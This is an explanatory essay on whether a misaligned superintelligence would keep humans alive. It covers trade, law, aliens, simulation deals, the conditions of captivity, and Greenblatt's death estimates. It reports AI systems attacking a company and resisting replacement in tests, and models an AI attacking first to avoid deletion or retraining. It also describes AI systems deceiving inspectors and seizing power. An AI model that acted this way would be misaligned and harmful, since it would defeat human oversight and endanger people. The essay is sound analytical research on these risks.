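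Some readers doubt how independent the investigation was. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators couldn't question the main model involved. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Besides this attack, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

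### From today's models to a superintelligence

Training seems to have given models some concern for people. They do worse work for harmful causes, and GPT-5.2 tried to spare cities. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, though some capable models were not. A superintelligence trained in a similar way might start with the same concern, but it would have to keep that concern while gaining far more power than any model has had in a test.

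In these tests, the models had much to lose by protecting people. The model in Anthropic's scenario could rescue the executive only by accepting its own replacement, and GPT-5.2 escalated when the alternative was defeat. A superintelligence with no rivals would give up far less by sparing people, so a system that failed these tests might still spare them. None of the experiments tested whether a model would make such a small sacrifice.

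Even perfect test results can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 perfect trials, that limit is one failure in 1,000, so a system that then made a million decisions about people's lives could fail about 1,000 times. This assumes that it behaves the same way outside tests, but no experiment can safely give a system control of the planet, and a superintelligence might easily detect whether its power was real.

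It is also unclear whether an AI system that cares about people would still do so after reflecting on its values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their preferences, which could preserve harmful goals as well as kind ones. The finding comes from forced choices about hypothetical futures, so it doesn't show how a system would resolve a conflict between its own goals.

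Further training could change a system's values before it had a chance to protect them. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. Developers could use the same method to strengthen a model's concern for people, but training for another purpose could weaken it just as easily.

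Companies want agents that keep working when a task gets difficult. OpenAI calls the main model in the July attack its "highly persistent internal model", and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) warns that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Developers can repeat their safety tests after each round of training to see whether a model still puts people's safety ahead of its task. These tests would catch an obvious decline in today's models, but they would be much less reliable for a system that could predict which answers its developers wanted.

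## Could trade, law or distant observers give it a reason to keep people?

A superintelligence that had lost all concern for people might still spare them if it expected to benefit. People might have something to sell it, it might rely on laws that protect them, or it might expect some distant party to reward it for keeping them alive.

### Ants and bees

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies, in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, that we would if we could talk to them, because we could then tell them what we want and promise to pay. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into cracks. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean,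 while a human cleaner in the US costs about $35 an hour. We can't take this work by force, because killing the ants would get us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

AI systems can talk to people, so the lack of communication that stops us trading with ants wouldn't stop them trading with us. Grace accepts that we may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us, since ants can do things we can't. But even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. Ants that moved out of a kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden would save the homeowner the trouble of killing them.

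That offer is worth only the resources an AI system saves by not using force. If clearing a valley by force takes 100 units of resources and paying the inhabitants to leave takes 60, the system will pay them. Once better robots reduce the resources needed for force to ten units, it will no longer pay them to leave.

Instead of trading with people, the AI system could take the land, energy and material they use and build machines that earn it more. If trade with a town earned the AI system five units a year, and machines built from the same resources would earn it 100, it would gain more by replacing the town, unless it would lose more in the process than it gained. Comparative advantage implies only that trading with the town is better than ignoring it.

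Honeybees are a more realistic comparison than ants, because people already get honey and pollination from them and give them hives and winter food in return, though the bees have no say in the exchange. Beekeepers who used straw hives often killed a whole colony to get the honey. Hives with removable frames later made it easy to take the honey without killing the bees. The bees' usefulness protected them much better once sparing them was the easiest way to get the honey.

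### Living things as a cooling system

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that life helps to regulate the Earth's climate, gave another reason why machines would need living things. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he argued that intelligent machines would want a cool planet and would have to keep the living things that help to cool it. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and life helps to offset the warming, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

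The danger he describes is real but extremely slow. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 110 million years. By the formula used earlier for waste heat, that would warm the Earth by 0.7 °C, or less than a millionth of a degree per century. Fast industrial growth could add as much heat in about ten years, so machines trying to avoid overheating would have to deal with their own factories long before the Sun became a problem.

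They could also cool the planet by shading it. Blocking 1% of the Earth's sunlight would take a sunshade of about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Peru. That is enormous by today's standards, but only about one 30-billionth of the area of a complete Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

Even machines that relied on life for cooling would need forests, algae and soil microbes more than they needed people, who currently warm the planet. If Lovelock is right, people could still benefit indirectly, because a planet cool enough for forests is probably cool enough for humans. But that would protect us only if the machines stayed on Earth and had no other reason to remove us.

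### A game between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein argue that current law makes violence between people and AI systems more likely. The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will. A misaligned system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who realise that have a reason to shut it down sooner.

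They model this as a game with two players, people and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For people, shutting down or retraining the AI system counts as an attack. The payoffs are only illustrative.

| | People attack | People ignore AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
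| AI ignores people | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI system, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is the better choice for both sides, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would do better if neither attacked.

Threatening the AI system with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. The AI system would have to get more than 1,000 for obedience to be worthwhile, and people would have to keep more than 3,000 for using it to be better than ignoring it. A total of 5,000 is enough for both. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead, no division would work. People would also be tempted to withdraw the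 right later, since every improvement in the AI system's treatment would come at their expense.

The two sides can't solve this with a contract not to attack each other, because the loser of a war would have no court left in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their example, each exchange is worth three units to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking.

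Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involve only humans, and neither side expected to make the other obsolete.

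### When the trade might end

The model depends on the trade continuing. If each exchange has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected gains never reach 5,000. An AI system that expected people to become useless after another 1,000 exchanges would have only 3,000 left to gain from peace, so it would do better to attack. People who foresaw that date would have a reason to attack before it. Salib and Goldstein say their peaceful solution requires a game with no known end.

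Fear of an attack could also start a war while trade was still profitable. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, attacking is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. The right to trade makes peace possible in this model, but each side still has to expect the other to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which could threaten people but would risk a great deal by fighting them. They accept that a system strong enough to defeat humanity reliably might need nothing from us. They also don't claim that legal rights would protect people who had nothing to offer, but they expect comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable for longer than many people think.

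They also mention a grimmer incentive for peace. People could set up a "dead hand" that would destroy valuable resources if AI took over, similar to a Russian system supposedly designed to launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had died. This might deter an attack for a time, but a false alarm could be disastrous, and the AI system would have a strong reason to disable the device before attacking.

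### Property law

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that shared law could protect people even after they stop working. AI systems would need property law to deal with one another, and robbing humans might weaken the laws that protect the AIs' own property. People could live on what they already owned, as pensioners do.

According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, Portugal's Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants who had lent money to the victims couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with anyone in Portugal. Robbing one group damaged trade for everybody, as Hanson would expect. But the Inquisition did it anyway because it kept the money while others bore most of the loss.

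Law restrains the powerful only as long as they need it. A superintelligence with no rivals could do without property law. Several AI systems might need property law among themselves but exclude people from it, as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between citizens while denying slaves the right to own anything. They might not have to break a rule to do so, since they could, for example, recognise only owners who let others inspect their code, which no human could do.

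Human property would be safer if it were hard to separate from property owned by AI systems. If people and AI systems held the same kind of shares in the same companies, cancelling the human shares might make every other shareholder worry about their own. This protection is plausible in a world of many AI systems of similar strength that developed under human law. It is less plausible if a single system seized power by force, because that system would already have broken the law.

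### Deals made early

People have the most to offer while they still control the computers. They could let an AI system pursue some harmless goal of its own, or promise not to delete it, in return for its help and a commitment to spare people later. Both sides would have to trust a promise about what happens after the balance of power has changed.

People might not keep their side of a deal with an AI. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the "Thucydides Trap", in which a strong country attacks a weaker one because it expects the weaker one to overtake it. The faster AI improves, the more reason people have to break a deal while they still can. Companies can make modest promises more believable by keeping them in public. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, though that promise would be worth little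 to an AI system if the company went bankrupt.

It is even harder for people to know whether the AI system will keep its side of the bargain. A deceitful system would offer the same assurances as an honest one, so people would have to inspect the system's mind and release it only if they found that it meant what it said. If they could do that reliably, they might also be able to build a safe system.

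Honesty is much easier to reward when people ask an AI system for little. Suppose their inspection passes 95% of honest systems and 90% of deceitful ones, and a deceitful system that passes hands over nothing. If people ask for half of everything the system will ever own, an honest system can expect to keep 47.5% and a deceitful one 90%, so deceit is the better choice. If they ask for only a billionth, an honest system can expect to keep almost 95%, so honesty is the better choice even though the inspection catches few deceitful systems. Sparing people might take a billionth of a superintelligence's resources or less, so an early deal could include it.

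A promise to keep people works only if the system can bind its future self. Once released, it would gain slightly more by breaking the promise, and nobody could punish it. It would need to have already made itself into something that keeps its promises, and then pass that trait on to every successor it built.

### Aliens it might meet

Aliens, as well as people, might be able to reward an AI system for sparing humanity. Hanson and colleagues' model of "grabby aliens" suggests that fast-expanding civilisations exist but are so far away that we haven't seen them yet. An AI system that spread through space might eventually meet one, and the aliens might want to know how it had treated its creators. This is the basis of a policy called "preserve progenitors", which says an AI system should keep its makers alive in case somebody later cares. How persuasive an AI system found this would depend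 on how it made decisions.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. An AI system that followed it would spare people if it expected to gain more from the aliens' reaction than it gave up by keeping people alive. Suppose it sees a one in a million chance of meeting aliens who would refuse to trade with the killer of its creators, and this trade would be worth a thousandth of all its resources. The expected loss from killing people is then one part in a billion of its resources, roughly 60 times what a patient system would lose through a month's delay. But if it thought it could fake the evidence, or that no aliens would care, it would no longer have this reason to spare people.

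Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Sparing people might be good news because it would suggest that AI systems of this kind are peaceful, and that peaceful ones tend to survive meetings with others. But if the AI system believed that ruthless civilisations were the ones that survived, it might take its own ruthlessness as a good sign.

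Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the behaviour of everyone who reasons the same way. Two AI systems that will one day meet, but don't know which will be stronger, might both favour a rule that the stronger leaves the weaker a billionth of what it has. The weaker would then survive, with almost no loss to the stronger. An AI system that reasoned like this might treat people well as part of a general rule about the weak. But it could also choose a rule that covers only other AI systems, since it will never be in the position of a human.

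All three versions have trouble with evidence. If sparing people takes very few resources, even a treacherous AI system could easily do it, so the aliens would learn little about whether they can trust the system. Distant observers might also be unable to tell flourishing people from people the AI system had forced to look happy. And an AI system that expected aliens to pay for humans could store brain scans and sell those, without keeping anyone alive in the meantime.

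### Payment from a simulation

The beings who reward the AI system might instead be the descendants of people who built a safe superintelligence. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity succeeds, it should simulate many worlds in which people are about to lose control of AI. An AI system that took over one of these worlds wouldn't know whether it was in a simulation.

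To earn its reward, the simulated system would have to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from destroying themselves. It would also have to alter itself so that neither it nor its successors could harm people, and do this before it became clever enough to test whether its world was real. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while a system that harmed people would get at most a server to run on.

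Giving up one planet to gain ten is worthwhile if the AI system thinks there is more than a one in 11 chance that it is in such a simulation. Suppose that, out of ten civilisations like ours, nine lose control and one succeeds and runs 100 simulations. There are then 100 simulated takeovers and nine real ones, so an AI system that can't tell them apart should be about 92% confident that it is in a simulation. If all 109 systems spare people, the simulated ones gain 1,000 planets in total and the real ones give up nine.

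The real AI systems never receive a reward, but they spare people because they can't rule out being among the systems that will. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade because the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Matolcsi notes that writing the proposal down may help, since a future AI system could read it and learn that some people intend to provide the reward. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tells AI systems directly that exterminating humanity is not in their interest.

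### Could the survivors afford it?

Nate Soares rejects most versions of this plan. In the essay that Matolcsi answers, Soares accepts that the AI system might be in a simulation, but sees no reason to think that the simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. Matolcsi replies that humans' descendants are among the beings most likely to simulate this moment in history. He concedes that if the AI system could think of many other plausible simulators with different wishes, it might ignore them all.

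In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argues that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI system that wants as many planets as possible will consider the total number offered, whether the simulators divide it among one copy or a million. In the example with ten civilisations, the successful one has to give up more than nine planets altogether, however many simulations it runs. Matolcsi agrees for AI systems that reason this way, but thinks large numbers of simulations might sway one that reasons less consistently.

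Soares's main objection is that there may be too few survivors to make the trade. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If alignment is in fact too hard for us, nearly every branch that starts from today will fail, even if we put humanity's chance of success at 50% because we don't know how hard alignment is. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, only about one branch in 38 billion trillion succeeds, and the survivors couldn't buy a single star for the failed branches even if they gave up everything they had.

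Matolcsi answers that any civilisation similar enough to ours could make the same offer, including versions of humanity that diverged 200 years ago, not just branches that split off today. Soares points out that this larger group would also include more failed civilisations to rescue.

How much a successful civilisation would have to give up depends on the ratio of failures to successes. Matolcsi estimates that an AI system would lose at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach by waiting a year. If one civilisation in ten succeeds, it could compensate nine AI systems for a year's delay with about one part in 11 million of its own resources. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, the share rises to about one part in 100,000, which still seems small enough to give up. Soares's objection therefore defeats the plan only if success is extremely rare among all the civilisations that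 might offer compensation.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, notes that the AI system could run simulations too. Suppose people have a 1% chance of winning and would run a million simulations if they did. An AI system that won could run about ten million of its own, in which killing people brought no penalty. Before winning, the system could then be 99.9% confident that it wasn't in a simulation run by humans. Matolcsi replies that running simulations takes relatively few resources, and that the AI system would also have to exceed the rewards humans offer. That seems right for a system that compares total rewards, but Bushnaq's countermove could work on one that considered only the odds of being in a human simulation.

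### Would the survivors pay?

People who survived might not want to hand over ten planets for the sake of people in another world. Matolcsi worries about this too. He would gladly make the trade now, while his friends are in danger, but a million years later he might consider it a waste, so he wants to commit his future self in advance.

Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory, doubts that anyone can make such a commitment today. He compares it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would probably keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Wei Dai answers that even this share might matter a lot to future people who wanted to put every resource to its best use.

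Another commenter, Buck, thinks people should promise only to consider the idea carefully later, because acausal trade could expose them to threats as well as offers. Their descendants might also object to creating simulated people who live through an AI takeover. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or characters who aren't conscious, and would otherwise give the simulated people a good life afterwards.

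The plan could still work if survivors had only a 50% chance of keeping their word, because they could make up for it by offering twice as much. It would fail if the AI system had no interest at all in what they offered. Decent people also couldn't make this deal with an AI system that wanted only to cause suffering, because they would refuse to give it planets for that purpose. Matolcsi hopes they could find something else that it wanted.

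### The costs that come first

An AI system could put off some of the sacrifices needed to spare people. It wouldn't lose much by letting sunlight reach the Earth until its Dyson swarm was nearly finished, and by then it could think about aliens and simulators far better than anyone can today. But it would have to hold back its weapons during the takeover and limit its industry soon afterwards, when it might still understand these bargains poorly.

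Matolcsi accepts that his plan might not prevent mass killing during a takeover. Under his rules, an AI system that killed half of humanity would lose about five of its ten planets. By the estimates he uses, the reachable universe contains around 15 billion galaxies, so raising its chance of winning by even one in a billion would be worth about 15 galaxies to the system.

Matolcsi's plan also requires a young AI system to be clever enough to follow the argument and bind all its successors, but not clever enough to discover that its world is real. To alter itself that reliably, it would have to solve much of the alignment problem. He would let it take as long as it needed, but a system with a close rival might not have the time. The system might also dismiss the whole argument, as many shrewd people would.

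An uncertain system has a reason to wait, because it can kill people later but can't bring them back. But it could also keep its options open by scanning everyone's brain and letting their bodies die. Matolcsi would offer only two planets for that, and only if the copies were conscious. An AI system that scanned people would therefore get eight fewer planets than if it left them alive. But if scanning them saved it a month's delay, it would gain about a quarter of a galaxy, so the simulators would have to offer far more than ten planets to keep people in their own bodies. Matolcsi is willing to offer more, and proposes that the simulators find out how much each system expects to lose by waiting and offer it significantly more than that.

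## In what condition would people be kept?

A superintelligence with a reason to keep people alive might have no reason to keep them free, happy or numerous. Proposals range from leaving people the whole Earth and a comfortable income to storing records of their brains. Much depends on the motive, since a system that kept people alive only to show them to aliens could accept conditions that one that cared about them would not.

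Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, all that matters is how life feels. According to desire theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as freedom, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The accounts give roughly the same answer about most lives today, because people usually want friends and enjoy having them. Their answers can differ sharply for people whose feelings and wishes a superintelligence has changed.

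### The Earth and an income

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) describes one of the most generous arrangements. He expects robot companies to do all the work by about 2050. Governments will tax them and pay the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reaches birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Everyone now alive could take part, and only humans would vote.

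In this plan, the companies look after people because their designers have built the law into their software, not out of kindness. As a result, the companies are not motivated to cheat. If one misbehaves anyway, the others must withhold their services from it or stop it by force.

People would have a lot of freedom in daily life. Some might live much as the Amish do now, and others mostly in virtual worlds. But the companies would compete for customers by studying how human minds work, and Moravec expects them to steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He would forbid people from turning themselves into powerful machines on Earth. Anyone who wanted to would have to give up their income, their vote and their legal standing as a human, and leave the planet with enough money to set up a home in space.

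Moravec didn't expect the retirement to last. In one of his examples, recorded in Elon University's archive of predictions, a company goes bankrupt and abandons its research machines in space. Unsupervised, they become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In a 1995 Wired article, also in the archive, he predicted that machines in space would outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. He doubted that humanity would survive long after that. The pensions therefore depend on every powerful machine obeying the law, including those that don't need human customers.

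In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a similar arrangement that relies on property instead of taxes. In his "libertarian utopia", many superintelligences own huge industrial zones but respect everyone else's property. Some groups of people ban advanced AI from their land and forbid selling that land to non-humans. They live much as people do today, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases. Elsewhere, landowners sell a small part of their land to AI systems in return for an income that will support them and their descendants forever.

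Tegmark sees no obvious reason why machines that need nothing from people would respect their property, or why the balance of power between the machines would last for millennia. The machines could also get people's land legally, for instance by offering to cure a sick child in exchange for some. He notes that low birth rates could drive people extinct in a few millennia, so the machines could also simply wait. If women averaged 1.4 children each, every generation would be about two thirds the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 1,700 years.

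### The Earth under supervision

A single superintelligence could also preserve the Earth and rule it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the 12 futures in Tegmark's book, three of which fit this description. All three could include everyone alive today, but they differ in how much people could decide for themselves.

The "gatekeeper" interferes least. Its only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and it does this as gently as it can. It might begin by spreading the idea that people are better off without one. If researchers tried to build one anyway, it could distract them, sabotage their work or, if necessary, erase their memories of it. It would otherwise leave people to run their own affairs, including their wars, and wouldn't intervene to prevent suffering or even extinction.

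The "protector god" wants people to be happy and to feel in control of their lives, so it helps them in secret. Tegmark suggests that such a system could have given Hitler a stroke in the 1930s. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen, such as a child dying of a disease it knows how to cure, and it can't hand over technology that people wouldn't plausibly have invented themselves.

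The "benevolent dictator" rules openly and cures every disease. It divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, religion, wildlife, parties and so on, and people can move between them. Everyone wears a device that can watch, sedate, punish or kill them. The system limits births and bans weapons. It also enforces each sector's rules, so two women who fell in love in a sector that forbids homosexuality would have to choose between prison and permanent exile from that sector. Many residents find life pleasant but pointless, because the system has already made every discovery and can supply anything they might make.

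The protector god and the dictator both require developers to have given a superintelligence a subtle understanding of human happiness, so a takeover by a misaligned system is unlikely to lead to either. The gatekeeper is more plausible, because a misaligned system that cared slightly about people but worried they might build a rival could leave them the Earth and guard them in much the same way.

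### Reserves and shelters

An AI system with a weaker motive might save people but not their planet. The shelters Ryan Greenblatt mentions in his notes for Redwood Research could hold everyone if the system started building them early enough, or a few thousand people if it didn't.

The people inside would have little freedom, because they couldn't survive outside and the system would control their air and water. They might still have plenty of room. Giving eight billion people 100 square metres of floor each would take 800,000 square kilometres, about the area of Turkey, plus space for farms. But a system whose only goal was to keep people alive would have no reason to provide more room than they needed to survive.

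Tegmark describes a reserve created by an AI system with a badly chosen goal. Its developers designed it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It confines them to a "happiness factory" with food, medical care, virtual reality and drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for other things. Since about eight billion people are alive now, the system could meet its goal even if seven in every eight died.

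### A small managed population

The "zookeeper" AI in Tegmark's book keeps at least enough people to breed because it finds them entertaining, the same reason we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It gives them food, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark points out that people design zoos mainly to please human visitors, so he expects life in a human zoo to be less fulfilling than it could be.

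*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some arguments give AI a reason to keep some humans, but argues that they don't require keeping anywhere near the present number. Keeping 5,000 people would save one in every 1.6 million people now alive. Within about a century, none of the people kept would remember life outside captivity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligence would keep even these few people alive out of curiosity. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, they argue that it could learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination. If it did value fascination, it could probably find or make something more fascinating than people.

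An AI system might also keep people because they are useful. An essayist who writes as A. Nobody imagines a system that keeps a human crew to repair its machines if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disables them. It would keep the crew small to save resources and reduce the risk of revolt. It would also keep its members comfortable, because people who depended on the system for everything they enjoyed would want to repair it.

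This job might protect people's minds. The essayist A. Nobody thinks the system would avoid altering people's brains or genes to make them obedient, because that might damage the inventiveness it needed in an emergency. It would rely on upbringing to make them obedient instead, and after a few generations people would be unable to imagine another way of life. The essayist expects the limit on births to cause the most trouble, since many people want children badly. If the system gave out permission to have children as a prize or by lottery, those who missed out might resent it.

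A superintelligence could presumably store spare robots in shielded vaults, which would make the crew unnecessary. *Living with AGI* accepts that AI wouldn't truly need people, and says in its discussion that the scenario is not necessarily the most likely outcome, or even the most coherent one.

### Uploads and stored scans

Uploaded people would need fewer resources than people who keep their bodies. In the parts of Tegmark's libertarian utopia where people and machines mix, some humans choose to upload themselves. They can share memories directly, and backup copies make them feel immortal. An AI system with the technology could in principle upload everyone, but Tegmark wonders whether it would bother, since an uploaded human might interest a far more intelligent being about as much as a simulated snail interests us. It might upload only a few examples of each type of person.

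An upload's freedom would depend on whoever ran the computer, who could pause, copy, edit or delete them. The operator could also save power by running them slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, an upload would notice nothing unusual from the inside, but a century would pass outside during each year they experienced, and any friends who had kept their bodies would soon be dead.

A stored brain scan would use almost no power, because nobody would be running it. Moravec mentions in passing that future machines might rebuild living people from digital recordings. According to Elon University, he said in the Wired article that robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. An AI system might store scans in case it had a use for them later, or to have something to trade. The system in *AI 2027* stores them after killing nearly everyone.

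A scan has no freedom and no experiences until somebody runs it. But a person facing certain death might reasonably prefer a small chance of revival to none.

### Altered people

An AI system could also keep people but change what they are like. Greenblatt gives the example of a system that rewires everyone to approve of it. Such a system would need a strong preference about the condition of existing humans, perhaps left over from training that rewarded human approval. He thinks this is unlikely. A commenter on his notes expects that if some of a system's training about people survived a takeover, the system would usually create crude simulated humans that praise its work around the clock.

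People might also be altered as part of a kinder plan. Moravec suggests that voters might let someone who wanted to become a machine leave one copy of themselves behind on Earth, psychologically modified to prefer staying.

An AI system could combine alteration with any of the other forms. A shelter would be easier to run if nobody in it wanted to leave. The system could alter everyone, and altered people might feel completely free because they would never want anything it refused to give them.

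### Where the accounts of welfare disagree

The table judges each form by the three accounts, for the people who survive.

| Form | How life feels | Whether wishes are met | Freedom, friendship and knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth and an income | Good for most | Mostly, except for people who want to direct the future | All present, though machines steer people's choices |
| The Earth under supervision | Very good under the dictator, mixed under the others | Mostly, except for people who want self-government or what the ruler forbids | Friendship and knowledge, limited freedom |
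| Shelter | Depends on the comfort provided | The wish to live, but few wishes about the outside world | Friendship, very little freedom |
| Small managed population | Possibly good | Yes, if upbringing has removed the other wishes | Friendship, but limited knowledge and no real freedom |
| Uploads | Whatever the operator allows | Yes, for people who accept being uploaded and like their new life | Possible, but the operator can remove them |
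| Stored scans | No feelings at all | Only the wish for a chance of revival | None |
| Altered people | Excellent, if the system makes them content | New wishes are met, old ones may not be | Possibly friendship, but no control over their own minds |

The accounts disagree most about the last row. A hedonist would think it wonderful if an AI system gave everyone a brain incapable of misery. The usual objection is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which A. Nobody also mentions, about a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while your body floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists can reply that people may refuse only because the machine is unfamiliar or they don't trust it to work.

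Desire theories give different answers depending on whether a person's earlier or later desires count. Suppose a woman wants to sail around the world and see her children become independent. An AI system rewires her so that she wants only to sit in a garden, and then gives her one. Her life now satisfies all of her current desires but none of her earlier ones. Greenblatt's test favors the earlier desires, because it depends on whether she would have accepted the change on reflection.

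But old wishes can't always have priority. Becoming a parent or joining a religion can change what someone wants, and we don't usually say that the earlier person has been wronged. That seems to be because people can usually think about those changes and resist them. This explains what is wrong with the forced rewiring, but it doesn't cover a child born into the repair crew, who never had other wishes for the system to override. A desire theorist could ask what the child would want if they knew about other ways to live, while an objective-list theorist could say more simply that the child lacks freedom.

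Objective lists have their own danger, because somebody has to decide what goes on them. A superintelligence that was sure it knew what was good for people might force them to study, make friends and have adventures, even if they hated it. Including freedom on the list helps, as long as the system can't trade freedom for more of the other items.

Accounts of well-being also disagree about deception. In another scenario in *Life 3.0*, people raise robot children, come to love them, and die believing that the robots will carry on human values. Tegmark points out that the robots might only be pretending to share those values until the last humans are gone. A hedonist would say those people lost nothing, because they died happy. On a desire theory, they could be worse off without ever finding out, because they didn't get what they wanted most.

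### Could anyone check that people were well?

Aliens or simulators who rewarded an AI system for treating people well would have trouble telling whether those people were happy or were being forced to look happy. Anyone deciding whether to enter a shelter or accept an upload would have the same trouble. The system could also alter people's brains so that they actually felt happy.

A perfect measurement of happiness would be enough to judge people's condition only if happiness were all that mattered, as hedonists believe. Under a desire theory, which holds that people are well off when they get what they want, an inspector would need to know what people had wanted before the system could influence them. To check whether people were free, the inspector would have to see what happened when someone refused an order or asked to leave.

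Complaints might be better evidence than praise that people were free. If only one person in 1,000 was inclined to criticise the system in public, a free population of eight billion would have eight million critics, so complete agreement would be suspicious. But the system could invent critics or allow a few harmless ones, and outsiders who realised that might stop asking for evidence at all.

A system that really treated people well would benefit from letting inspectors in early and preserving records from before it took power. Inspectors would still have to trust that it hadn't altered the records, the people or the inspectors themselves. The people in its care might not know whether it had, and under a protector god, many of them would doubt that the system even existed.

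### Outcomes worse than death

A life of severe, lasting pain with no freedom and no hope of change would be bad on all three accounts. Such lives could result from the threats Greenblatt worries about, or from a system that counted only how many humans were alive and kept them alive in misery even if they no longer wanted to live.

Death has always limited how long a person can be made to suffer, but an AI system might be able to repair a body repeatedly, and an upload need not wear out. Tegmark warns that in his libertarian utopia, where the only law protects property, a vindictive person could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy, inflicting more intense pain than a biological body could feel, for far longer. A stored scan carries the same risk if its owner loses control of it. Anyone asked to consent to a scan would have to consider who might run it and whether that person could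 be stopped.

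## How likely are death, captivity and survival?

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. But he gives a number for nearly every step, so readers can replace any number they disagree with and see how much the estimate changes.

Greenblatt's main results are a 25% chance of extinction and expected deaths of about 50%, both assuming that a takeover has happened. Expected deaths are the average share of people who die across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An expectation of 50% could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance of everyone dying.

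### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because they expected a reward. If they had one, he sees about a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, for example because they were impatient or in a race. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

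0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%. He also gives about a 30% chance to a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources. That lowers his 20% to 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which would save people in a few more cases. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

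| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Hostile motives | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or to 22% if the causes are independent and we allow for their overlap. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are

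0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but it fits his other figures. In takeovers that don't end in extinction, industrial expansion would kill about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself about 21%. With a few more deaths from hostile motives, and allowing for overlap, the total is about 36%.

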